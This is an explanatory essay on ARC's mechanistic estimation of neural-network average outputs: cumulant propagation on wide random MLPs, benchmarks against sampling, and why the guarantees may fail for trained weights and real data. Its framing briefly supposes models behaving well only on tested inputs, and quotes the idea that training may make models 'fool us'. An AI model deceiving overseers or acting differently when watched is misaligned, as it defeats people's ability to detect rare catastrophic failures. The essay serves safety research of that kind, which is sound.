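# Do heuristic estimation results on random neural networks transfer to trained ones?

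## What is a heuristic estimate, and what does it achieve on random networks?

A heuristic estimate of a neural network's behaviour is a prediction of the network's average output, derived from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) instead of from test runs. The usual method, sampling, is to run the network on many inputs and average the outputs. Most research on heuristic estimates comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. ARC now calls them mechanistic estimates. In May 2026 its researchers showed that, for one class of networks with random weights, these estimates can be far more accurate than sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. Every network has random weights before training, but nobody uses it until it is trained, so the value of the result depends on how much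 of it also holds for trained networks.

A model that does something catastrophic on one input in a billion will almost certainly look harmless in a test of a million inputs. To address such rare failures, ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophic output from the model's structure, so that developers can train the model to reduce that probability.

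### The estimation problem

The networks in question are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), about the plainest kind there is. An MLP takes a list of $n$ numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and repeats. With $L$ hidden layers it computes

$$M_\theta(x) = W^{(L+1)}\,\phi\big(W^{(L)}\cdots\phi(W^{(1)}x)\cdots\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $n$ is the width, and $\phi$ is the activation function. The default choice for $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

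Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, pose the following problem. Draw every weight independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, a standard starting point for training ReLU networks. Hand the weights to an algorithm. The algorithm must return

$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal N(0,I_n)}\left[M_\theta(X)\right],$$

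the average output of that particular network over inputs whose entries are independent standard Gaussians.

This problem differs from the one studied in most theory of wide networks, which holds the input fixed and averages over the choice of weights. Physicists call that an annealed average, and they call an average for one fixed set of weights a quenched average. For these MLPs, the annealed average is zero for every output because the last layer's weights are as likely to be positive as negative. The average output of one network is generally not zero. With a single hidden layer, its typical size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.8, and its sign depends on the weights, so an algorithm has to read the weights to find it.

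The baseline is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on $N$ random inputs and averages the outputs. The expected squared error is the variance of a single output divided by $N$, so reducing it to about $\varepsilon^2$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs. Each run multiplies by a few $n\times n$ matrices, so at fixed depth sampling takes on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ operations. The error formula holds for any network, trained or untrained, deep or shallow, which makes sampling hard to beat in general.

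Wu and colleagues compare methods by their mean squared error at matched compute. They give each method the same number of floating-point operations (FLOPs, single steps of arithmetic) and average its squared error over many random networks. Sampling's mean squared error halves when its compute doubles, so sampling would need a hundred times as much compute to match an estimator with a hundredth of its error.

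### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's own account of the programme, offers a working rule that a mechanistic estimator should never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the network's parts as well as the whole, so if two neurons rise and fall together on a hundred sampled inputs, the estimator may not conclude from those samples that they do so in general.

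*Competing with sampling* gives an example of how strict this is. Suppose a network reads $n$ bits and outputs 0 or 1, and a crude argument from its structure gives an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs someone tries. A sampling estimator would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic one would estimate $100/2^n$, because it counts the hundred inputs it has checked and still predicts 0 for all the others. ARC defends this seemingly absurd answer by arguing that if the network does always output 1, there is a short structural reason for it, and the estimator should change its prediction for the unchecked inputs only when it receives that reason.

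Mechanistic estimates appeal to safety researchers because a capable system might behave well on exactly the inputs that testers think to try. But the rule only restricts what an estimator may infer, and doesn't guarantee that its answers are accurate. Mechanistic estimates typically chain together unproved simplifications, such as treating two quantities as independent or a distribution as Gaussian. The older name, "heuristic", refers to these simplifications, since the essay uses it for a quantitative approximation made without necessarily having a rigorous justification. One of the essay's examples is estimating how many numbers below $2^{30}$ have an even number of prime factors. A mechanistic estimator can start from an even split, check some of the numbers, and correct only for those, assuming that the answer for one number carries no information about another. Nobody has proved that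 assumption, and according to the essay, such an estimator "could have terrible performance". Showing that an estimator is accurate takes a theorem or an experiment, each of which covers a particular class of objects.

### Cumulant propagation

For random MLPs the estimator that works is cumulant propagation. It carries a summary of the distribution of activations (the numbers inside the network) from one layer to the next, with no particular input in play at any point. The summary consists of cumulants, statistics that come in orders. The first two are familiar:

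$$\kappa[X_i]=\mathbb{E}[X_i],\qquad \kappa[X_i,X_j]=\mathbb{E}[X_iX_j]-\mathbb{E}[X_i]\,\mathbb{E}[X_j],$$

that is, the mean and the covariance. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The user picks a maximum order $K$ and tracks nothing above it, apart from one small addition described below. With $K=2$ the method treats each layer's activations as jointly Gaussian and goes by the name of covariance propagation. Parts of this are old. Wu and colleagues trace formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU's output back at least to Frey and Hinton in 1999, and the general method to a 2022 paper by Christiano, Neyman and Xu.

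The procedure starts from the exact cumulants of the input distribution, which has mean zero, identity covariance, and all other cumulants zero. It then alternates between two operations.

At a matrix multiplication, the mean vector $\mu$ becomes $W\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ becomes $W\Sigma W^\top$. Higher cumulants follow the same pattern, with one copy of $W$ for each index. This step adds no error of its own, but updating the roughly $n^K$ cumulants of order $K$ takes on the order of $n^{K+1}$ operations.

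At an activation function, the method has to approximate. Covariance propagation treats each neuron's input as a Gaussian with the tracked mean and variance, and computes the average of $\phi$ over that distribution. In the first layer of a ReLU network, the input has mean 0 and variance about 2, so the mean after the ReLU is about 0.56. The method multiplies the covariance between two different neurons by the average slope of $\phi$ at each, which is one half here, so the covariance falls to a quarter of its former value. This is the leading term of a longer series, and the method drops the rest. When $K$ is 3 or more, the method also uses the higher cumulants it tracks to make further corrections, through an expansion in polynomials suited to Gaussian distributions. It then discards everything above order $K$ and carries the approximate summary into the next multiplication. The final estimate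 is the tracked mean at the last layer.

With one hidden layer, the estimate is exact because the inputs to the first activation function are Gaussian. From the second layer on, the inputs are weighted sums of many non-Gaussian numbers. If the weights are random and the layer is wide, such a sum is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem, and the cumulants that the method discards are small.

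The textbook version does not work well enough, however. A cumulant in which the same neuron appears more than once, such as a neuron's variance, is much larger than one that involves only different neurons, and dropping the tail of the series there causes lasting error. Wu and colleagues therefore handle the repeated cases separately and, when $K$ is odd, also track one extra number that summarizes the most important part of the next order. When they removed both adjustments, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider. They found the adjustments by working out which terms are large in a network with random weights, so the algorithm's details, as well as its general idea, are fitted to random networks.

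### Theorems and benchmarks

The main theoretical finding is that, for a network of width $n$, tracking cumulants up to order $K$ gives a mean squared error of order $1/n^K$. To reach a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$, the basic algorithm takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, which is the same order of time as sampling takes. A second version compresses the tables of cumulants of order three and above, which reduces the time to order $n/\varepsilon^2$ and makes it faster than sampling by a factor proportional to $n$.

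The proofs assume that the depth stays fixed while the width grows, and that the weights and inputs are independent Gaussians. They cover only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe that the results extend beyond polynomials and use ReLU in all their experiments. The method saves a factor of $n$ only when the target squared error is of order $1/n^2$ or smaller, an accuracy for which sampling would need roughly $n^2$ runs. The guarantee concerns the average over random networks, so it does not rule out large errors on a particular set of weights, such as one chosen to defeat the method.

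The theorem is about large $n$ and leaves open what happens at any given width, so Wu and colleagues also ran the algorithms on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. They computed the true averages by brute force, with $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) samples per network, and repeated each configuration on five random networks. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and roughly 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. The algorithms also did badly on narrow networks, where a higher $K$ sometimes made the estimate worse. Results were similar with GELU and tanh, two other common activation functions. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a form of sampling that spreads its inputs evenly, improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, well short of the gains from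 cumulant propagation on the shallow networks.

Those factors compare numbers of arithmetic operations. When measured in seconds on a graphics processor, the new algorithms compare less well, and they are still faster mainly on networks with 2 hidden layers. Wu and colleagues attribute this to unoptimised code. Their operation counts also leave out redundant work that the current code does and a better implementation would avoid. I see no reason in principle to doubt that explanation, but nobody has yet shown a speed-up in running time for deeper networks.

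### Rare outputs

Cumulant propagation's advantage over sampling grows for rare events, the case that motivates the work. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function of a 4-layer network with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding the threshold. They tested 205 random networks of width 256, grouped by that probability, and ran cumulant propagation with $K=3$ using computation comparable to 5,695 samples. An event much rarer than 1 in 5,695 usually doesn't appear in that many samples, so sampling returns zero. When the event does appear, the estimate is far too high. For such events, sampling therefore has a larger squared error on average than always answering zero.

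Cumulant propagation kept its relative error under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that, around two in a million. It was more accurate than every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower. At the lowest probabilities, no method did much better than always estimating zero. One alternative used samples to measure the mean, variance and third cumulant of the threshold's inputs, and extrapolated from those. It was more accurate than a version that used only the mean and variance, but less accurate than cumulant propagation. So the departure from a Gaussian shape matters in the tail, and on these networks calculating it from the weights worked better than measuring it from samples.

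### The depth limit

The method is known to become less accurate as depth increases, even on random networks, because each layer adds some error to the summary it passes on. Sampling does not accumulate error this way. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$, and their measurements at width 256 roughly follow that curve.

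A public contest that ARC runs with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, provides evidence from outside ARC. In the announcement, ARC conceded that its methods "break down as the depth grows" and invited people to improve on them. Entrants attempt the task described above within a fixed budget of operations, and AIcrowd's rules allow any method, including sampling. Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of width 256. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries tended to be variations of sampling.

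*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's forum post, collects figures from the published write-ups. In one contestant's measurements, the organisers' $K=3$ code beat sampling by a factor of 46 at depth 4 but by only 1.3 at depth 32, where it was also unstable. At $K=4$ the program ran out of memory. These numbers deserve some caution because the census is LLM-assisted and unrefereed, and many of the strongest entrants published nothing. Still, the figure at depth 4 falls inside the range that Wu and colleagues reported, and it comes from someone with no stake in their paper. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, by another entrant, reports a similar result. An estimator that tracked the full covariance lost to plain Monte Carlo, and the team ended up with an improved sampler that scored 23 times better.

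For Phase 2, the organisers changed the networks to width 1,024 and 16 layers, specifically to make cumulant methods more competitive. This lowers the depth-to-width ratio from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in the 4-layer, width-256 benchmark. Submissions close on 17 October 2026, so there is no final ranking yet.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC regards the result on wide MLPs as one instance of a much broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle. The average-case version is roughly that, for any architecture and any level of accuracy, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling with the same compute, on average over random networks of that architecture. A stronger version also covers trained networks, provided the estimator receives extra information about their structure. Neither version is yet a precise mathematical statement, because "mechanistic" has no formal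 definition.

The support for the average-case form is a set of solved examples, including wide MLPs of fixed depth. ARC also reported in 2025 that it had matched sampling on several problems that do not involve neural networks, such as estimating how much of a sphere lies on the chosen side of every plane in a random set, and how often a random logical formula is true. Substantial gaps remain. Wu and colleagues do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on random MLPs as depth grows without limit, or on narrow ones when very high accuracy is required. ARC expected random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, to be much harder than MLPs because reusing weights can produce structure by chance.

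In all the solved cases the objects are random, and the estimator doesn't need to account for how they were produced. A trained network's weights, however, reflect its training history. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the paper for a wider audience, says that "our methods rely on the networks being randomly initialized."

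## Which properties of random weights do the estimators need, and what does training do to them?

Cumulant propagation runs on a network's actual weights, whether or not they are trained. Randomness matters for the argument that its answer will be accurate. The error guarantee is for the average error over weights drawn independently at random, so it doesn't cover trained weights.

### What the algorithm reads and what the guarantee assumes

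Covariance propagation can capture a good deal of learned structure. Its matrix-multiplication step uses the actual matrix $W$, so the step adds no error of its own, whatever training has done to $W$. For example, training might raise one neuron's average input from 0 to 1, or make two neurons respond to the same feature, so that they rise and fall together. The method captures both changes because both follow from the numbers it multiplies.

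The proof by Wu and colleagues works up the network one layer at a time, averaging over an independent Gaussian weight matrix at each layer while holding everything below fixed. Products that contain an odd number of weights average to zero. In products with an even number, the weights pair off, and each pair contributes a factor of $2/n$. These factors keep the high-order cumulants of the inputs to a layer's activation functions small. The largest fourth-order cumulants are typically at most of order $1/n$, and the largest sixth-order ones at most of order $1/n^2$.

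The argument uses independence in two places. The weights within a matrix must be independent of one another so that they pair off when the proof averages over them. The matrix must also be independent of its input activations so that the proof can average over the matrix while holding the activations fixed. Training undermines both assumptions because it computes every weight update from the activations.

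The guarantee no longer holds once the dropped cumulants are no longer small. The estimate may still be good, because large errors can cancel out or occur in parts of the network that hardly affect the output. ARC says only that in a trained network "specific higher-order deviations can become much more important". Wu and colleagues suggest that the missing guarantee may be one reason a small network learned slightly less efficiently from mechanistic estimates than from ordinary samples.

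### Correlated pairs

At an activation function, covariance propagation keeps only the first term of a series for the covariance between two different neurons. When their inputs $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ are jointly Gaussian, the full series is exact:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi(Z_i),\phi(Z_j)\right]=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k!}\,\hat\phi_k^{(i)}\,\hat\phi_k^{(j)}\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_i,Z_j]^k .$$

The coefficient $\hat\phi_k^{(i)}$ is, roughly, the average $k$-th derivative of $\phi$ over the distribution of $Z_i$. (ReLU has a corner, but an equivalent definition without derivatives covers it.)

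On a random network, dropping the terms after $k=1$ adds little error. Two neurons in the same layer share all their inputs but weight them independently, so their correlation is usually around $1/\sqrt n$. At $n=256$ that is $1/16$, and its fourth power is about 0.000015. If training raises their correlation to 0.5, the fourth power is 0.0625, about 4,000 times larger.

The coefficients soften this considerably. For two ReLU neurons whose inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the series begins

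$$\frac{\rho}{4}+\frac{\rho^2}{4\pi}+\frac{\rho^4}{48\pi}+\cdots$$

At $\rho=1/16$ the first term alone is about 2% below the true covariance. At $\rho=0.5$ it gives 0.125, which is 14% below the true value of about 0.145. Most of that gap comes from omitting the squared term; the fourth-power term contributes only about 0.0004. A 14% error in one covariance is not serious by itself, but a trained layer may contain many such pairs, and the estimates for later layers use these covariances.

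This failure is also easy to repair. A method that Kuang and Lin published in 2026 calculates the covariance of a Gaussian pair after a ReLU exactly, without truncating a series. Wu and colleagues left the exact calculation out because it barely changes the error on wide random networks. It could matter more on trained networks, but it still assumes that the two inputs are jointly Gaussian, which is not true in the next case.

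### Dependence that pairs do not show

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $x_3=x_1x_2$. Any two of the three are independent, so every pairwise covariance is zero, but any two determine the third. The signs stand for activations inside a network; non-Gaussian inputs are a separate issue.

These signs are the inputs to a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$. The signs sum to 3 when $x_1=x_2=1$, which happens a quarter of the time, and to $-1$ otherwise. The neuron outputs 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so its mean output is 0.25. Covariance propagation uses only the mean and variance of the neuron's input, which are $-2$ and 3. It treats the input as Gaussian and estimates a mean output of about 0.107, less than half the true value, even though the means and covariances it used were exact.

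Two ReLU neurons are enough to build a dependence like this, because they can compute an absolute value, and $x_1x_2 = |x_1+x_2|-1$ when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each $\pm 1$. Since $x_3$ encodes whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree, a network that learns to detect this agreement has learned $x_3$.

One such triple would have little effect among hundreds of other inputs, so take a neuron that sums $n/3$ independent triples, with a weight of $+1/\sqrt n$ or $-1/\sqrt n$ on each input. The variance of the sum is 1. The third cumulant measures how lopsided the distribution is, and each triple contributes $6/n^{3/2}$ to it if the product of its three weights is positive and $-6/n^{3/2}$ if the product is negative. If the weights align with the triples, so that all the products are positive, the contributions add up to $2/\sqrt n$. If the weights have random signs, the contributions mostly cancel, and the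 total typically has a size of about $3.5/n$. At $n=768$, the third cumulant is 0.072 with aligned weights and typically about 0.0045 in size with random signs, a factor of 16 smaller.

Neither number is large, because with 256 independent triples the sum is close to Gaussian even in the aligned case, by the central limit theorem. If the sum goes through a ReLU that switches on at 1, a Gaussian calculation comes out roughly 3% too low with aligned weights and typically within 1% of the truth with random ones. Alignment has a larger effect on how quickly the error shrinks with width. Covariance propagation's guarantee is a squared error of order $1/n^2$, which is compatible with a third cumulant of order $1/n$. An aligned third cumulant of order $1/\sqrt n$ can leave a squared error of order $1/n$. Running the network on $n$ samples also gives a squared error of order $1/n$, and takes about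 as much compute as covariance propagation, up to a constant. In this example, then, alignment removes the whole advantage over sampling that grows with width, and which method is better depends only on constants.

Raising $K$ to 3 would help here because the method would then track the third cumulant of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. But the same construction works with more signs. If the fourth sign is the product of three independent ones, any three of the four are independent, and the dependence first appears at fourth order. For any $K$, there is a dependence among $K+1$ signs that no combination of $K$ or fewer different signs reveals, and each increase in $K$ multiplies the compute needed for the basic algorithm by about $n$. On random weights, one can stop early because cancellation keeps the missing terms small, but training might produce weights that make those terms add up.

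### Low-rank, aligned updates

The form of a training update gives good reason to expect alignment. When a network trains on one example, a weight matrix changes by a matrix of the form $g\phi^\top$, where $\phi$ is the vector of activations from the layer below and $g$ gives the direction in which each neuron in the layer above should move. This change has rank one and responds only to the part of an input that lies along $\phi$.

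Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, describe a trained matrix as its random starting point plus a sum of such terms. In a scaling where the initial weights have size about $1/\sqrt n$, this reads

$$W = W_0+\frac1n\sum_t g(t)\,\phi(t)^\top .$$

At $n=256$ the initial weights are around 0.06, and one term changes a typical weight by about 0.004, or 6%. When activations resemble $\phi$, these small changes can still contribute as much as the initial weights. The initial weights multiply the activations with random signs, so the $n$ products largely cancel, leaving a total of order 1. The changes give $n$ products of size $1/n$ that all have the same sign, so they also add up to order 1.

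Such an update causes no problem in the matrix-multiplication step, but it does at the activation function, because every neuron in the layer now receives a common signal, scaled by its own entry of $g$. If that signal supplies half the variance of each of two neurons' inputs, the inputs have a correlation of magnitude 0.5. The common signal is also a sum of activations whose weights match the activations, which can make third and higher cumulants accumulate as they did in the aligned triples. This is an inference from the form of the update, since Lauditi and colleagues study the weights and do not run an estimator.

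The update depends statistically on $W_0$, because the activations in $\phi$ came out of a network that already contained the initial weights. Most of the standard theory of a random matrix with a few added directions assumes that those directions are independent of the matrix, so Lauditi and colleagues had to develop a theory without that assumption. This dependence rules out the simplest repair for an estimator, which would be to treat a trained matrix as fresh random weights plus an independent correction.

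Making the network wider doesn't obviously help. Lauditi and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, and found that the learned directions developed in much the same way at widths from 256 to 2,048. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a related result for a "student" network learning from the outputs of a "teacher". As the number of inputs grew, the random parts of the accumulated change shrank, but the part due to the teacher did not become negligible.

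### Heavy-tailed weight spectra

The most extensive measurements of trained weights are of their singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches each of a set of perpendicular directions. For a large matrix of independent random weights, these values follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, a distribution with a sharp upper edge. A large $n \times n$ matrix of such weights with variance $2/n$ stretches no direction by more than about 2.83.

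Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney argued in a series of papers from around 2019 to 2021 that the squared singular values of well-trained networks are distributed differently, with no sharp edge and a tail that falls off slowly, like a power law $u^{-\alpha}$. They also argued that the exponent $\alpha$ predicts, without any test data, how well a model performs. Later work has tried to explain this observation. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the final layers of an image classifier and of Pythia-12B, an open language model. A score computed from the final layer's singular values alone tracks test accuracy across several families of models. Their theory also implies that the tail can be too heavy, and that the best models have tails close to an optimal heaviness.

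Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, stress that in trained networks the spectrum has a heavy tail even though the weights themselves do not. The central limit theorem can fail either because one term dominates a sum or because the terms depend on one another. If they are right, the weights pose little risk of the first problem, and dependence is the main concern.

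Suppose a 256-by-256 matrix has squared singular values proportional to $1, 1/2, 1/3$ and so on, and receives inputs that vary equally in all directions. Its 256 outputs then vary mostly along a few directions, and by a common measure (the squared sum of the variances, divided by the sum of their squares) they behave like about 23 independent quantities. Even if the next layer's weights were entirely random, two of its neurons would typically have a correlation of about 0.21 instead of 0.06, and the fourth power of the correlation would be over 100 times larger. This makes the truncated covariance series less accurate and weakens the assumption that each neuron adds up many independent contributions. The rate of decay in this example is made up for illustration. The spectrum also doesn't show whether the stretched directions line up with the activations, so it can't by itself determine how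 large an estimator's error will be.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) considered two possible causes, strong correlations among the weights and heavy-tailed fluctuations in each weight over time, and showed that the second was possible. Hodgkinson and colleagues reject the second as the main cause because measured weights aren't heavy-tailed. They also doubt that the data alone are responsible, since different architectures trained on the same dataset don't produce similar power laws. Their model combines correlations in the data, the course of training, and structure that the architecture favours. According to *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026), recent experiments have produced heavy tails without random noise in the gradients. Large steps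 on the full training set first created a single spike and later a heavy tail.

The cause of these changes matters for estimation mainly because it affects whether a modified theory could average over the weights. If noise alone produced the heavy tails, the weights might still be random in a way that allows this. Correlations that come from the data are harder to deal with because they are tied to what the network computes.

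Nor is it clear how universal heavy tails are. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) found three outcomes under different training settings: a spectrum that did not change, one with a single spike, and one with a heavy tail. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) tested whether a power law fitted each matrix of a transformer significantly better than an exponential did, and singled out the matrices that passed. One value matrix in the first encoder layer passed in every set-up. Differences within a single model are common. In *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024), the query matrices of a transformer's attention layers departed further from the random law than the output matrices did. (An attention layer has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output.)

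Measurements of how far trained weights depart from randomness can be misleading. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) points out that a matrix's shape affects its spectrum, so comparing a square layer with a long thin one may give inaccurate results. The choice of threshold also matters. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 pretrained transformers and counted the singular values above an estimated Marchenko–Pastur edge. In LLaMA-2-7B's query matrices, an average of 1,519 of 4,096 singular values (37%) exceeded the edge, and they accounted for 88% of the sum of squared singular values. But for square matrices such as these, the study estimates the noise level as half the median squared singular value. With that estimate and the standard formula for the edge,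 a purely random square matrix would have about 31% of its singular values above the edge, accounting for about 72% of the sum. Most of the apparent structure in those counts would then come from the threshold rather than from a real departure from randomness.

Their experiments with deleting singular values are more informative. When they removed 7,013 of the singular values below the threshold from the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 66% to 25%, the level of guessing. So the part of a spectrum that looks random can contain a good deal of what a model has learned. An estimator that kept the large singular values as structure and treated the rest as noise would lose that information.

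### Outliers and non-Gaussian features

If the weight matrices were independent, their large weights would also line up on the same neurons only by chance. Transformers keep a running list of activations, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Dewage and colleagues looked for positions in this list where a layer's weights were unusually large, meaning more than four standard deviations above the average. In LLaMA-2-7B, one position stood out in the output matrices of all 32 layers, and 54 of the 4,096 positions stood out in at least three layers for some type of matrix. Such repetition would be extremely unlikely if the weights were random and independent.

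The study measured weights and didn't test whether the same positions also carry unusually large activations, though that is a natural guess. If they do, the versions of cumulant propagation that average across neurons are the most vulnerable to error. With $K=1$, the method tracks a separate mean for each neuron but only one average variance for the whole layer. Suppose 255 activations have variance 1 and one has variance 256, so that the average is about 2. If a neuron in the next layer gives every activation a weight of 1/16, its input has variance about 2, and the method estimates this correctly. If training has raised the weight on the high-variance activation to 1/4, the true variance is about 17, but the method's estimate is only about 2.1.

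Covariance propagation tracks every variance separately and would get 17. But with $K=3$, the extra fourth-order number is a total for a whole layer, and the method could make a similar mistake there. Wu and colleagues justify such totals partly by symmetry. A Gaussian random matrix has no preferred directions, so it makes sense to keep a total over all of them. A trained matrix with favoured positions lacks this symmetry. No measurement has yet connected these particular outliers to an estimator's error, so this too is an inference.

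There is even less evidence about non-Gaussian features. To know which cumulants an estimator can safely drop, one would want to measure the third and fourth cumulants of activations in each layer of trained networks and compare them with their sizes at random initialization. None of the studies of spectra does this. Hodgkinson and colleagues include activation matrices among those with heavy-tailed spectra, but a spectrum of activations describes only their covariance, which the method already tracks. The sign triples show that variables with an ordinary covariance matrix can still be far from Gaussian.

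### Lazy training and feature learning

How far any of this applies depends on how much a network changes during training. For very wide networks, theory describes two extremes. In lazy training, each weight moves so little that the network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights around their starting values. In the usual version of the theory, the input to each hidden neuron shifts by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ as the width $n$ grows. The output can still change a great deal, because many tiny changes add up. In feature learning, the inputs to hidden neurons change by an amount that does not vanish as the network gets wider. Lauditi and colleagues move between the two extremes by varying a single number that scales the output, and their networks become lazy as that number goes to zero.

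Lazy training keeps the weights close to their random initial values. If the hidden layers barely change, their cumulants should be almost the same as at initialization, and the error in estimating them should probably be similar.

For the output layer, suppose the estimated means in the last hidden layer all have small errors of about the same size $e$. Output weights of size $1/\sqrt n$ with random signs combine them into an error of about $e$. If the signs of the weights matched the signs of the errors, the total would be $\sqrt n\,e$, which is 16 times as large at $n=256$. There is no reason to expect training to produce this worst case. But random output weights avoid it because they are independent of the layers below, and even lazy training removes that independence.

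ARC has considered a version of this problem in which the hidden layer is exactly random and only the layer after it is trained, an extreme case of lazy training. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work there, because for the worst choice of trained weights the largest cumulants need not be the low-order ones. For example, with a wide enough hidden layer, such a network can closely approximate the product of four of its inputs. For independent standard Gaussian inputs, that product has mean 0, variance 1 and third cumulant 0, like a standard Gaussian, but its fourth cumulant is 78 instead of 0. If a ReLU follows, the true average is about 0.20, while a Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives 0.40. ARC's concern is about the worst case, and gradient descent may usually find weights for which the method works better, but nearly random hidden weights are not enough to guarantee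 a good estimate.

Feature learning also removes the reassurance about the hidden layers. The learned directions remain as the network widens, so the usual remedy of increasing $n$ need not restore the theorem's conditions. But practitioners have good reason to want feature learning. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, the networks that ended up with heavy-tailed spectra learned the relevant features and generalized better than those whose spectra stayed closer to the random case, either unchanged or with one added spike.

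Feature learning can still leave most of the randomness in place. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the bulk of the singular values still followed the Marchenko–Pastur law after training, and only a few moved out of it. An estimator might be able to track those few directions separately and treat the rest as random, although the dependence between the two parts would complicate this. Lauditi and colleagues found that training reshaped the whole bulk in tasks with many possible outputs, such as language modelling and sorting images into ImageNet's many categories. Their exact theory for networks of any depth holds the batch size and the number of training steps fixed while the width grows. They consider that limit too optimistic for large models, which train on far more data than it allows for.

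## What changes when the inputs are real data?

Cumulant propagation starts from the cumulants of the inputs. Wu and colleagues use standard Gaussian inputs, whose cumulants are known. But nobody can write down a formula for the distribution of photographs, or of the questions people ask a chatbot. A developer has only a collection of examples, and Wu and colleagues list inputs of this kind among the key challenges they leave open.

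### What reaches the first layer

With Gaussian inputs, the estimated means after the first activation function are exact for any weights. With real data they may not be, because covariance propagation estimates a neuron's average output from only the mean and variance of its input. Suppose the input to a first-layer ReLU neuron has mean 0 and variance 5. Covariance propagation gives an average output of 0.89, which is correct if the input is Gaussian. If the data instead form two equal clusters, and the neuron's input has variance 1 around +2 in one cluster and around −2 in the other, the true average is 1.01. If the images differ in contrast, so that the input has standard deviation 1 for half of them and 3 for the rest, the true average is 0.80.

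Clusters in the data harm the estimate less when the weights are random, because random weights on many inputs rarely align with the direction that separates the clusters, while a trained classifier's weights are likely to. One remedy is to propagate each cluster separately and average the results. Wu and colleagues cite a 2022 method that used separate cumulants for each class of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

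Correlated inputs are easier to handle at first, because the first multiplication can use their measured covariance matrix directly. But the correlations between neurons with random weights are then no longer as small as $1/\sqrt n$. In natural images, a few broad patterns account for most of the variance, and the rest falls off roughly as a power law. This raises the correlations, just as the heavy-tailed weight matrix did in the previous section.

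Measuring the higher cumulants is much harder. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, is a list of 3,072 numbers. Such images have about 4.7 million distinct variances and covariances, and about 4.8 billion distinct third cumulants. The 50,000 training images contain only 154 million numbers, so nobody can estimate all the third cumulants without strong assumptions about their structure. We also can't replace the images with a simpler distribution that has nonzero third cumulants but no higher ones. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) points out that no such distribution exists, because a distribution with finitely many nonzero cumulants has none above order two.

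Text has a similar problem. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) proves that the moments of encoded sequences of tokens (the words and word fragments a language model reads) are the frequencies of token combinations. The mean and covariance of text therefore record how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur, and omit anything that depends on three or more.

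### Learning the data, analysing the model

Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, proposes in his 2026 essay *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the estimator may learn the input distribution from samples, but must still work out from the weights what the model does with those inputs. He argues that some sampling is unavoidable because deduction cannot reveal how many people ask a chatbot for homework help and how many want relationship advice.

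This is an exception to ARC's rule against assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Winer justifies it by arguing that gradient descent has heavily optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, "and quite possibly to fool us", while nothing has optimised nature's parameters in this way.

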